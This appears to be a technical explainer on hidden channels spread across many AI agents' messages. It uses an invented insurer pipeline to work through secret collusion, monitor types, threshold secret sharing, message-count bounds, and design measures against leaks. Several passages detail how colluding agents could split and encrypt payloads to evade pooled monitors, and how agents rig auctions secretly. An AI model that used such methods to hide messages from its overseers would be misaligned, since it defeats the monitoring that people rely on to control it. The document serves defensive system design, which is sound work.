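# System designs that break hidden channels spread across many AI agents' messages

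## How a hidden message can be spread over many agents, and what a designer can change

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, programs built on large language models that read text, use tools and act on what they find. The agents split a job and coordinate by messaging one another, under rules about who may tell what to whom. A hidden channel is any way for agents to pass information that the rules do not permit. It can run inside permitted messages, as when an agent writes a good report but hides a few extra bits in its choice of words. The hidden information is called the payload. In a distributed channel, several agents each carry a small part of the payload, and a collector, which may be another agent or an outsider, reassembles it.

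Suppose an insurer has eight worker agents that open claim files and write one short report per claim. A ninth agent, the coordinator, checks the reports and forwards them to a tenth, the payment agent, which pays or refuses the claims and deals with banks outside the company. To open the files, the workers hold a 128-bit key to the claims archive. The payment agent should learn only the findings in the reports, not the key. If a compromised worker pasted the key into a report, even a simple filter would catch it. The leak is much harder to detect when each of the eight workers uses a few bits of the key to choose between several equally good phrasings.

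### The prisoners' problem

Security researchers usually reason about such channels with a story that Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, proposed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange notes if he reads each one first and finds it innocent. The prisoners therefore need steganography, which hides the existence of a message, because cryptography hides only its meaning.

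*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the story to a classified arms control problem that Simmons wanted academics to look at. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, for example, the number of missiles without revealing their location. The insurer has the same difficulty because its reports have to get through, and whoever writes them has some freedom in how to write them.

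A warden who only reads the notes is a passive monitor, and one who also alters them is an active monitor. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning but, judging by the reply, broke a code that depended on the choice of word.

A passive monitor needs some idea of what innocent messages look like. It gets this from the cover distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which an honest agent would send each possible message. If honest workers write "recommend payment" in half of their approvals and one worker writes it in nine out of ten, a monitor with a long enough log will detect that worker's departure from the cover distribution. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes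 a detector whose measurements are still pending. It gives the general rule that detection depends on the gap between honest and doctored messages, and that a sender can narrow the gap only by sending less hidden information. Perfectly undetectable steganography is an exception because it leaves no gap.

Anderson and Petitcolas assume, as cryptographers usually do, that the warden in the story knows the prisoners' method and lacks only their secret key. The insurer does not have this advantage. Ghanem drops the assumption for AI agents, arguing that a competent adversary will not reuse a known code.

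### Why checking agents one at a time is not enough

Simmons's warden watches one stream of notes between two prisoners. The insurer has eight streams to watch, and running the same check on each worker separately can miss a message spread over several of them. Ghanem describes this failure on a procurement platform where supplier agents from competing firms submit bids. If some of the agents share a convention about phrasing, timing or the order of queries, they can settle who wins each round and at what price, while every bid looks defensible and no single transcript is incriminating. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning logs, where agent A's and agent B's logs each look benign but the two agents together carry out an attack.

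*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two message bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bits are independent in an honest system and always equal in a dishonest one. Looking at one bit alone can't distinguish the two systems, but comparing both bits over many runs can, because independent bits match only half the time. In the paper, both bits come from a single sender over two rounds, but the arithmetic is the same for one bit from each of two workers.

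A monitor that pools the agents' logs will find bits that always match. Senders can hide a payload better with threshold secret sharing, which splits it into shares so that any group smaller than a set number reveals nothing about it.

### Secret collusion among AI agents

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the prisoners' problem to AI safety as a formal question. Its model has *n* agents and a channel for every possible group of agents. Each channel works like a shared message log, where all members of the group receive whatever one member posts. The insurer's ten agents, counting the coordinator, can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The pipeline needs only nine links, eight from the workers to the coordinator and one from the coordinator to the payment agent. A designer therefore never has to provide most of the channels the model allows.

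Motwani and colleagues count a hidden transmission as successful when the receiver's estimate of the payload shares some information with the true payload and the monitor notices nothing. They describe monitors of several strengths. The weakest reads all channels. A stronger one can also inspect each agent's internal state and rerun the agent to see how it would behave. Both are passive, but each has an active version. The active version of the first can inject its own messages, and the active version of the second can also change the agents' states.

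They also explain why agents might collude without being told to. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and a set of conditions, such as not committing fraud. Suppose also that colluding helps with the main goal, and that agents lose points on the conditions only if they are caught. Secret collusion then scores higher than honest work, because it does better on the main goal without a penalty, and higher than open collusion, because it avoids the penalty. Agents need no intent to deceive for this to happen, only training that pushes them towards a badly specified objective. The argument does depend on collusion helping with the main goal, which a designer can sometimes prevent by giving agents tasks in which they gain nothing from one another's private information.

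An active monitor can remove codes that depend on wording by paraphrasing every message. Even an ideal paraphraser, however, leaves the sender free to choose what to say. Motwani and colleagues prove that the semantic entropy of the message, which measures this remaining freedom, is an upper limit on how much hidden information can still get through. For example, if a worker may list either of two true findings first and the paraphraser keeps their order, the worker can use that order to send a hidden signal.

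They tested GPT-4 and five less capable models, and concluded at the time that monitoring and standard security practice would probably contain the risk. Pandey and colleagues later had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hide one private bit in each of 8,192 messages that routed incident reports. A public decoder recovered every bit, while generic monitors performed near chance. The model routed 98.60% of reports correctly, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender.

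### Counting the messages

A designer who cannot rule out a hidden channel can still ask how many messages it needs. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, starts from the classical bound: the information a receiver can recover is at most the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages that pass through it. Some messages may never reach the collector, because the coordinator drops them or sends them elsewhere. Allowing for that loss, the count becomes

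N ≥ B / (b × f)

where N is the number of messages the workers send, B is the payload in bits, b is the hidden information that one message reliably delivers to the collector, and f is the fraction of messages that reach the collector. The quantity b covers only what the collector can recover. Bits that a sender puts in and a paraphraser destroys do not count.

If each report delivers 4 bits and every report gets through, the 128-bit key needs 128 / 4 = 32 reports, or four from each of the eight workers. A monitor that tests the workers one at a time has only four doctored reports from each to judge by.

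The 4 bits per message are an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and real values could be much higher or lower. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that ordinary agent messages have room for several hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word), so capacity grows in proportion to message length. At only two bits per token, a 100-token report could hold 200 bits, enough for the whole 128-bit key. That is a theoretical maximum, and the channel can work without reaching it. The experiment by Pandey and colleagues delivered one bit per message, a rate that would require 128 messages to send the key. Four bits per message fits a system that already restricts its senders somewhat, or senders who limit what they hide to avoid detection.

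The fraction of messages delivered affects the floor in the same way. If only half of the reports reach the payment agent, the floor rises from 32 messages to 64. The workers may need to send more than that. If they send 64 messages and each has a one-half chance of getting through, fewer than 32 will arrive nearly half the time. To be 99% sure that 32 arrive, they would have to send about 85. But senders with a clever code and a long payload can get close to the floor, so a cautious designer plans around the floor and doesn't count on senders needing more.

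Spreading the payload over eight workers leaves N unchanged but shortens the time. If each worker sends one report per round, eight workers deliver 32 bits a round and finish the key in four rounds, while one worker would take 32. The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels (the older name for hidden channels), part of *The Rainbow Books*, likewise adds up the rates of channels that run in parallel on ordinary computers. The guide also tells evaluators to assume the worst case, with no noise, no delay and no time lost on synchronising sender and receiver. That is sound practice for agents too, since b and f depend on how well the colluding agents cooperate, and a test with unpractised agents will make the design look safer than it is.

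How large N should be depends on the payload. The 1993 guide gives the example of a 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks the key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking the key takes more than eight hours. But a channel of 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable in a system that holds 10,000 satellite images, because it leaks less than 0.2% of them in an hour.

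Raising the number of messages needed to leak a secret doesn't protect very small payloads. Schroeder de Witt points out that agents that reason about what they send will use a narrow channel for whatever does the most damage, which may be a single bit, such as whether a claimant has a particular diagnosis. At 4 bits per message, one report is more than enough. A higher message count protects keys, documents and databases, but to protect a damaging yes-or-no fact, a designer has to close the channel almost completely, keep the fact away from the workers, or limit what the payment agent could do with it.

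### What a designer can change

Two of the things a designer can change stand in the formula: the bits per message and the fraction delivered.

The formula assumes that the payment agent can tell which piece of the key each report carries. If reports arrive in random order and without sender names, b shrinks, because the senders must either use some of their few bits to label the pieces or use a code that works without labels but carries less.

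The risk of detection works differently, because it limits how many messages the senders can send before they are caught. If a monitor is likely to raise the alarm after 50 doctored reports, a payload that needs 32 gets out, but one that needs 200 probably does not. A modest monitor can therefore help a lot when other measures have already raised N.

Designers have five main measures at their disposal, and most of them act on more than one of these quantities.

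| Measure | Quantity it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Context isolation: agents cannot read each other's prompts, memory, files or messages except through named paths | Fraction delivered; knowledge of order and sender | Closes side routes to the collector, and makes it harder for workers to agree during a run on who sends which piece |
| Random routing and batch shuffles: the system picks recipients at random, or holds messages back and delivers them in random order without sender names | Fraction delivered; knowledge of order and sender | Sends some pieces away from the collector and mixes up the rest |
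| Limits on length, rate and timing | Bits per message; risk of detection | Leaves less text and fewer timing choices to hide bits in, and gives a monitor more time |
| Canonical forms: one fixed wording or code for each permitted meaning | Bits per message; risk of detection | Takes away the choice of expression, so that any departure from the form stands out |
| Pooled monitoring: one detector tests the logs of many agents and sessions together | Risk of detection | Finds patterns that no single agent's log contains |

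A rate limit alone does not change N. It helps when the payload loses its value over time. For example, if the insurer replaces the archive key every few hours and the workers cannot send 32 reports in that time, the payment agent will have only part of the key when it expires.

In theory, the effects of measures that act on different factors multiply. Cutting b from 4 bits to 1 raises the count for the key from 32 to 128, and also halving f raises it to 256. This holds only if one measure does not weaken the other. No published experiment appears to test all five on one pipeline.

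## Splitting a payload with threshold secret sharing

The eight workers at the insurer could cut the 128-bit archive key into eight 16-bit pieces and send one piece each. If three workers' reports never reached the payment agent, it would lack 48 bits of the key. Senders who expect losses need pieces that can replace one another. Threshold secret sharing splits the secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them (the threshold) can rebuild it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

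In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) wanted a safe way to store cryptographic keys. A breakdown can destroy a single copy, and every extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key. The paper starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want any six of them to be able to open a cabinet. This would take 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir used arithmetic instead.

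Senders in a distributed channel have a similar problem, because some pieces will go missing and a monitor may catch others. Secret sharing is therefore a convenient model of a split payload, and it lets a designer count messages exactly.

### Shamir's scheme by hand

A threshold of two relies only on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so it uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps around to 0 after 10. For example, 13 becomes 2.

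Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer, whoever makes the shares, picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

A collector with the first two shares knows that f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 2. The slope of the line is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

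Someone who holds only the first share knows that f(1) = 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random with equal chances, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. This property is called perfect secrecy, and it holds regardless of how much computing power the shareholder has.

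A higher threshold needs a higher-degree polynomial. For a threshold of five, the dealer uses a polynomial with the secret as its constant term and four random coefficients, which five points are enough to determine. For a 128-bit key, the numbers are about 128 bits long instead of running from 0 to 10. Shamir points out that the dealer can also issue more shares at x = 9, 10, 11 and so on without changing the old ones.

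George Blakley found a different scheme in the same year, and *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) credits him and Shamir with independent inventions. In Blakley's scheme, according to TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions*, the secret is the first coordinate of a randomly chosen point, and each share is the equation of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) through that point. With a threshold of two, the point might be (7, 4) modulo 11, and two of the shares might be the lines y = 2x + 1 and y = 5x + 2, which cross only at (7, 4). One line alone contains a point for every possible first coordinate, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Shamir called Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and Shamir's is the better choice for counting messages.

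### What perfect secrecy costs the sender

In any threshold scheme with perfect secrecy, each share must be at least as long as the secret. Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025), in *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*, credit this theorem to Karnin and colleagues. Suppose a 128-bit key is split so that five shares are needed to recover it. Someone with four shares knows nothing about the key, so every 128-bit key is still possible. The fifth share must determine which one is right, so it needs at least as many possible values as there are keys, which takes at least 128 bits.

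Suppose the workers split the archive key into eight shares, any five of which rebuild it. At the assumed 4 bits per message, each 128-bit share takes 32 reports. The payment agent must receive 5 × 32 = 160 reports to rebuild the key, and the workers together send 8 × 32 = 256. Sending the key without secrecy or protection against loss took 32 reports.

Rules more complicated than a threshold can require even longer shares. In *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, Williamson (2026) constructs a rule for nine participants under which the shares together must be at least 15 times as long as the secret, compared with only nine times for a threshold scheme of the same size.

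Senders who don't need secrecy can use a plain erasure code, which also lets any five of eight pieces rebuild the payload, but a single piece may reveal part of it. Five pieces together only have to hold 128 bits, so each is about 26 bits long and fits into seven reports. The workers send 56 reports, and the payment agent needs 35 of them. It needs 35 rather than 32 because 26 bits do not quite fill seven reports.

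Ramp schemes lie between these two. Their shares reveal nothing up to a lower threshold and the whole secret from an upper threshold on. *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes* (Stinson and Wei, 2016) describes the standard construction. The dealer cuts the secret into several blocks, uses them as coefficients of the polynomial, and fills the remaining coefficients with random numbers. The more coefficients carry payload, the shorter the shares. At best, a share's length is the secret's length divided by the gap between the two thresholds. If all five coefficients carry payload, no randomness is left and the scheme is an erasure code.

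The table gives the whole range for the archive key, which any five of its eight shares can rebuild. The share lengths follow from the theory, and the message counts are calculated from an assumed 4 bits per message.

| Scheme | Shares that reveal nothing | Bits per share | Messages per share | Messages received | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold scheme | up to 4 | 128 | 32 | 160 | 256 |
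| Ramp scheme | up to 3 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 128 |
| Ramp scheme | up to 2 | 43 | 11 | 55 | 88 |
| Ramp scheme | 1 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 64 |
| Erasure code | none | 26 | 7 | 35 | 56 |

*Secure Distributed Storage* (2024) explains that between the two thresholds of a ramp scheme, the leak grows linearly with the number of shares. In the 43-bit version, three shares reveal a third of the key and four reveal two thirds.

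Partial leaks matter because a collector can guess what is missing. Four pieces of the erasure code contain 104 bits of the key. The missing 24 bits leave about 17 million candidates, which an ordinary computer can try quickly if it has an encrypted file to test them on. The payment agent would then need only 28 reports. The formula gives a floor of 32 because it counts the whole payload, including bits the collector can guess. A designer protecting a key should therefore subtract those bits from B before calculating N. Guessing the rest does not work this way against perfect secret sharing, because four shares rule out no possible key.

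Encryption can also provide secrecy with much less overhead. If the workers and the payment agent already share a key, the workers can encrypt the payload and spread the result with an erasure code. This kind of encryption does not lengthen the payload, so the count stays at 35, and a monitor that decodes a few pieces learns nothing useful without the key.

If the agents have not agreed on a key beforehand, the encryption key has to travel with the payload. In an older scheme by Krawczyk, which Aureliano and colleagues describe, each share contains one *k*-th of the encrypted payload plus a full-length share of the key. With a 128-bit payload, a 128-bit key and a threshold of five, each share is about 154 bits, longer than a plain Shamir share. Aureliano and colleagues reduce each share to one *k*-th of the combined length of the payload and key, and prove that no shorter share is possible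 under reasonable assumptions about the encryption. But at a threshold of five, their construction works only if the payload is at least four times as long as the key, or 512 bits in this example.

For a long payload, such as a one-megabyte database, perfect secrecy makes each share as long as the payload itself, 8 million bits. The newer scheme cuts each share to about 1.6 million bits, almost the same as with an erasure code. The extra data that perfect secrecy requires therefore helps the defender only against leaks of short secrets, at most, and only if the senders want secrecy and have no common key. A designer who assumes that leaking the archive key takes 160 messages could overestimate the protection more than fourfold.

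Even very short payloads need shares of a minimum size. *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet (2020)* proves that a one-bit secret with a threshold of five needs shares of about 2.6 bits if there are more than five shares. Splitting a claimant's yes-or-no diagnosis would thus take five messages instead of one if each message carries 4 bits, or 15 if each carries only one bit.

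### How many shares have to get through

The threshold helps a defender who can stop some of the shares because, under perfect secrecy, four shares reveal nothing about the payload when five are needed. If each of the eight shares arrives independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least five arrive is the sum of the binomial probabilities for five through eight arrivals. The collector succeeds more than 99% of the time at *p* = 0.9, 81% at 0.7, 36% at 0.5, and about 6% at 0.3.

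The senders can respond by issuing more shares. With 20 shares at *p* = 0.3, an average of six arrive, and the chance of at least five arriving rises to about 76%. The defender would have to cut *p* to 0.1 to bring that chance back down to about 4%. Sending 20 shares with perfect secrecy takes 20 × 32 = 640 messages, while an erasure code gets the same 76% with 20 × 7 = 140. Losses protect a system far better if the senders can also send only a limited number of messages.

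Each of the eight workers could instead send the whole key once. This takes 256 messages, the same as five-of-eight secret sharing, but the payment agent needs only one copy, so at *p* = 0.5 it gets the key 99.6% of the time instead of 36%. Secrecy makes the channel much more fragile, and senders who mainly fear losing messages have good reason to do without it.

These figures depend on what the system blocks. Suppose the eight workers carry 20 shares, with three each for four workers and two each for the other four. If the system blocks whole workers, and each has a 30% chance of getting through, shares from the same worker arrive or are lost together, and the chance of success falls from 76% to 68%. To estimate the effect of losses, a designer needs to know whether they affect workers, sessions or single messages.

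A simple split is least reliable when each message arrives or is lost independently. A share spread over 32 reports is complete only if all 32 arrive. If each report has a one-half chance of arriving, that happens about once in four billion attempts. The senders would need a code that spreads the payload over all their messages, so that any large enough set of them is sufficient to recover it. The earlier estimate of about 85 messages for a 99% chance of success assumed an ideal code of this kind.

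Lin and colleagues calculated how much secret data one-bit shares can carry, which fits the channel of Pandey and colleagues, where each message hid one bit. Ordinary threshold schemes do not work with many shares this short, and *Discrepancy for Random Linear Codes* (2026) notes that ramp schemes are the best possible when the participants far outnumber the possible values of a share. Lin and colleagues also allow a negligible chance of leakage and of failure. If a fraction ρ of the shares suffices for the collector to recover the secret, and a monitor can read a fraction τ without learning anything, then for long secrets *N* one-bit shares can carry at most about *N* × (ρ − τ) bits.

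If each message is a share, this gives a message count. If half of the messages arrive and the senders don't need secrecy, sending the key takes 256 messages, as in the earlier formula. If a monitor could decode a quarter of the messages and the senders want it to learn nothing, they need 128 / (0.5 − 0.25) = 512. A real code for a payload as short as 128 bits would need somewhat more.

### What a monitor could recognise

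Shares look like random numbers. The archive key is random, so a five-of-eight polynomial has five random coefficients, and any five shares are as random as five independent draws. A monitor that extracted five shares perfectly from the reports could not distinguish them from noise unless it already had the secret.

The first five shares determine any sixth share. Stinson and Wei give the general rule that any share is a weighted sum of any *k* others, with weights that everybody can calculate. In the example modulo 11, the threshold is two and the third share always equals twice the second minus the first: 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Unrelated random numbers pass this test one time in eleven, so a few matches would expose the scheme, and with 128-bit shares a single match would be conclusive.

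Erasure codes have the same weakness. Five pieces of a random payload look random together, and only pieces beyond the fifth create a dependence. The senders could avoid this by sending exactly five, but at *p* = 0.5 all five would arrive only 3% of the time. So the more messages the system loses, the more extra pieces the senders need, and the more dependence there is for a joint test to detect.

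The insurer also has the advantage of knowing its own archive key. Stinson and Wei observe that *k* − 1 shares and the secret together determine any other share. A monitor that tests for a particular payload can therefore find a dependence among five shares instead of six. In the small example, twice the first share minus the second is 20 − 2 = 18, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11.

All these tests assume that the monitor can read the hidden numbers, which requires knowing how the workers turn bits into wording. A monitor without that knowledge has to look for weaker statistical traces in the pooled logs. Workers who share an encryption key can remove even the exact dependence among the shares by encrypting each share separately with fresh key material. Encrypting only the payload before splitting it would leave the shares on one polynomial. Aureliano and colleagues define a pseudorandom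 encryption as one whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits, so shares encrypted this way would pass any practical test on their values. The monitor could then rely only on departures from the cover distribution.

### Where the model misleads

Shamir's scheme assumes a single dealer who chooses the random coefficients and gives everyone a share. The insurer's workers have no dealer. Each already holds the key, but if each chose its own coefficients, the shares would come from different polynomials and would not combine. Shamir uses this property as a defence by having the dealer regularly replace the polynomial, so that shares stolen at different times cannot be combined if they come from different polynomials. To split a key together, the workers would need the same random numbers or a way to agree on them.

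An erasure code requires less coordination because the workers don't have to agree on random numbers. They still need the same code and a rule for who sends which piece. Training or a common prompt could supply both before the run, and isolating the workers during the run would not prevent that. The payment agent must also know which piece is which, and random routing can remove that information.

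Simpler ways of splitting a payload need hardly any agreement. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) includes *payload splitting* among the attacks on AI agents. An attacker distributes a harmful instruction over harmless-looking fragments and lets a model put them together. This uses no polynomial or threshold, and the model may be able to fill small gaps from context. A count of exact bits can therefore overestimate how many messages the senders need for a payload in ordinary language.

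For keys the error can go the other way, because secret sharing needs exact copying and a language model that has to work a 128-bit number into its prose may well get some of it wrong. A single error is enough to spoil the result. If the second share in the example arrives as 3 instead of 2, the slope becomes 4 and the rebuilt secret is 6, with no sign of a mistake. Surplus shares help here too, by exposing the error, because 10, 3 and 5 do not lie on one line modulo 11.

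Making up for a missing share takes one surplus share, but correcting an altered share generally takes two. A five-of-eight scheme can therefore recover the secret with three shares missing, but with only one altered. Defenders would do better to alter messages than to drop them if the payment agent couldn't check the recovered secret. But the secret is a key, so the agent can try all 56 ways of choosing five shares out of eight and test each result on an encrypted file, which means altering a share does no more damage than deleting it.

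The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that the senders want each piece to reveal nothing on its own. At the insurer, hiding the secret from the other workers is pointless because they all hold the key. Hiding it from the monitor matters only if the monitor can decode single pieces, and by then it has already discovered the channel. The senders would still have some reason to conceal which secret they were leaking, but hardly enough to justify sending 160 messages instead of 35.

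Not every payload has an all-or-nothing threshold. Half of a customer database is still worth about half as much to a thief as the whole, so each message that gets through does some harm, and the defender has no safe number of leaked shares to stay below.

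## Listing the paths between agents and measuring how many bits each can carry

To use the formula N ≥ B / (b × f), a designer needs values for B, the payload size, and b, the number of hidden bits per message. To find them, the designer has to decide which secrets matter, list every possible path from a worker to the collector, and measure or bound how many bits each path can carry.

### Choosing the payload

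Eight bidders who want to rig an auction need one bit to agree to hold back and three bits to name the winner. A 128-bit archive key or a one-megabyte database, which has about 8 million bits, would take far more, so the number of bits needed must be calculated separately for each secret.

A channel is usually measured by its capacity, the highest average rate at which it can carry information reliably over a long time, but this measure can understate the danger to short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that a channel with zero capacity can still do harm. In their example, each use of the channel delivers one bit perfectly but takes twice as long as the use before it. If the first bit takes one tick, a 4-bit message, such as a code for a claimant's diagnosis, arrives after 15 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, and a 128-bit key would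 take 2¹²⁸ − 1 ticks, longer than the age of the universe even at a billion ticks per second.

They therefore propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. The designer states how long a leaked message may be, how quickly it may leak, and how accurately. For the insurer, one rule might be that no worker can tell the payment agent a yes-or-no fact within a day with more than 55% accuracy. For a key or a database, the message count is more convenient.

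### Listing the paths

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, provides a useful starting list of seven channels. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reuses the list and sorts the channels by how much freedom the sender has in what it writes. The examples from the insurer are invented.

| Channel | Example at the insurer | Form |
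|---|---|---|
| Final output | Letter to the claimant | Free text |
| Messages between agents | Claim reports | Free text |
| Tool arguments | Search terms sent to the claims archive | Structured fields |
| Tool results | Records the archive returns | Mixed |
| Shared memory | Case notes that several agents can read | Structured fields |
| Logs | Records of each agent's reasoning | Free text |
| Artifacts | Saved assessments and spreadsheets | Mixed |

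Ogundoyin and Ikram point out that only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient. This limits any filter that relies on knowing who will receive the data, because a log or a saved file can reach an agent that the sender never addressed.

The seven channels cover content, but agents can also signal by how and when they act. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for a secure operating system for AI agents, bans raw data streams but lists four routes that remain: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether a call happens at all, and the choice among several legitimate wordings or orderings. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calculates how many bits such signals can carry in agents' web requests. Making or not making a request carries one bit. Choosing one of *k* addresses, or one of *k* distinguishable delays, sizes or numbers of requests, carries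 log₂ *k* bits. The order in which an agent visits *k* pages carries up to log₂(*k*!) bits, or 15.3 bits for eight pages.

Some systems also let models pass each other their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally before it produces words. One such system reportedly uses 50–80% fewer tokens than agents that exchange text, but a transcript does not record the hidden states. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in simulated auctions. They optimised a single fixed vector to make low bids more likely and inserted it into the input of a colluding bidder. Compared with independent bidding, the share of low bids rose by 56 to 63 percentage points in three model families and by 17 in a fourth. Because the vector was always the same, it could convey little more than "bid low". The receiving model's prompt announced a private signal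 and asked the model to infer the intent, and the cartel members also had instructions to suppress bids. The experiment therefore does not show that agents would invent such a code or that the vector alone caused the whole shift.

The surest way to complete the list is to start from the collector and identify everything it can observe that any worker can influence. If the payment agent can see when someone last opened each claim file, the workers can signal to it through which files they open, without sending it a message.

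### What output checks miss

AgentLeak also shows how much can pass through channels that nobody inspects. It contains 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives the agents a store of private data, typically 29 fields, of which the task requires about three. The researchers ran every scenario on five models released in 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They used planted markers, pattern matching and a language model judge to find private fields outside the permitted set. The judge mattered most, because 82% of the leaks detected were paraphrases or other disclosures that pattern matching would miss.

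In the two-agent runs, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of cases, messages between agents in 68.8% and shared memory in 46.7%. The two internal channels averaged 57.8%, 2.1 times the rate for final outputs. With only one agent, final outputs leaked in 43.2% of runs, so a company that checked only outputs would think that adding a second agent had improved privacy.

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that in 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), the output was clean but an internal channel leaked. Some channel leaked in 68.9% of runs, so checking outputs alone misses about 60% of the runs that contain a leak. The paper reports 41.7% as the share of violations that output checks miss, but it is a share of all runs.

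These rates measure over-sharing, such as a scheduling agent that passes on a whole medical record when the appointment date would do. Half of the scenarios include an attack, but messages between agents leaked data about as often without one (69.3%) as under the strongest attacks (66.3%). No agent tried to hide anything in an innocent-looking report, so the results give no figure for b. They also come from pairs of agents, and the full-scale test covers only three of the seven channels. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62–86% of cases. Ordinary work already sends large amounts of data through the internal paths, so designers should log and measure those too.

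### Testing what a collector can recover

The direct way to measure b is to build a hidden channel and test it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes such a test. A sender hides a random bit in a message, the system's defences process the message, and an accomplice guesses the bit from what comes through. After many trials, the tester compares the guesses with the true bits.

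Suppose the accomplice is right 75% of the time. To turn this into bits, the tester calculates the mutual information, which is the collector's uncertainty before the message minus its uncertainty afterwards. Before the message, 0 and 1 are equally likely, which is one full bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the collector's guess is right with a probability of 75% and wrong with a probability of 25%. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a right guess carries 0.415 bits and a wrong one 2 bits. The average is

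0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits

The message has removed 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits of uncertainty. At that rate, the senders need about 680 messages to deliver the 128-bit key, because the collector guesses three bits out of four correctly but can't tell which guesses are wrong. They also need a good error-correcting code to get near 680. If they repeated each bit and the collector took a majority vote, they would need about 50 repetitions per bit, or some 6,400 messages, for a 99% chance of delivering the whole key.

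Channels with the same 75% accuracy can carry different amounts of information. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that accepts an update only if every user agrees. A colluding user can always force a refusal, but cannot guarantee an acceptance because somebody else may object. If a refusal stands for 1 and an acceptance for 0, every 1 arrives correctly. If half of the 0s arrive as 1s, accuracy is again 75%, and the channel carries 0.31 bits per use, so sending the key takes only about 410 uses. If the collector instead reads half of the messages perfectly, knows which ones, and guesses the rest, its accuracy is still 75%, but each message carries half a bit, so 256 messages are enough. Testers should therefore record how often each sent value arrives as each received value, including "don't know", and calculate the mutual information from those counts.

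Small samples cause another error. Even when a defence has destroyed the channel, chance will push the measured accuracy slightly above or below 50%, and the conversion turns either result into a positive number of bits. With 100 trials, a destroyed channel will appear to carry about 0.007 bits per message on average. For a table with two rows and two columns, the reference-monitor paper corrects for this by subtracting 1 / (2*N* ln 2) bits, where *N* here is the number of trials.

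Even after the correction, a small test leaves uncertainty. If the accomplice gets 75 out of 100 guesses right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 82%. Sending the key could then take between 390 and about 1,800 messages, and a cautious designer uses the lower figure.

A recovery test gives a lower bound on b, because a better-trained pair of agents might deliver more than the pair tested. Pandey and colleagues' trained model, which got every hidden bit through, would score a full bit per message in the same test, but that may not be its maximum, since it was given only one bit per message to send.

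### Counting the permitted messages

Calculating an upper bound on a message's capacity requires no colluding agents. A message that can take only *M* distinguishable forms can carry at most log₂ *M* bits, whatever encoding the sender uses.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses a fixed filter between a model and its tools to limit what a compromised model can leak through its tool calls. The filter passes only requests for declared capabilities and turns everything else into a refusal. With 15 declared capabilities there are 16 possible outcomes, because a refusal is also a signal, so each request can carry at most 4 bits. This bound covers only which outcome occurs, so the timing of the request needs a separate entry in the list of paths.

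The insurer could apply the same count to its reports. A form with three possible recommendations and 20 reason codes allows 60 different reports, so each report can carry up to 5.9 bits. That total includes the honest finding, so a hidden message must be less than 5.9 bits whenever somebody checks the finding against the claim file.

The upper bound for free text is very high. *StateBridge* (2026), a paper on communication through hidden states, calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most 1,101 bits. At that rate, a 100-token report could carry about 1,720 bits, though most of that capacity comes from word sequences that no honest worker would write. This limit doesn't apply to hidden states, whose capacity depends on their numerical precision and on how much the receiving model can interpret. A vector of 1,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 16,000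 bits.

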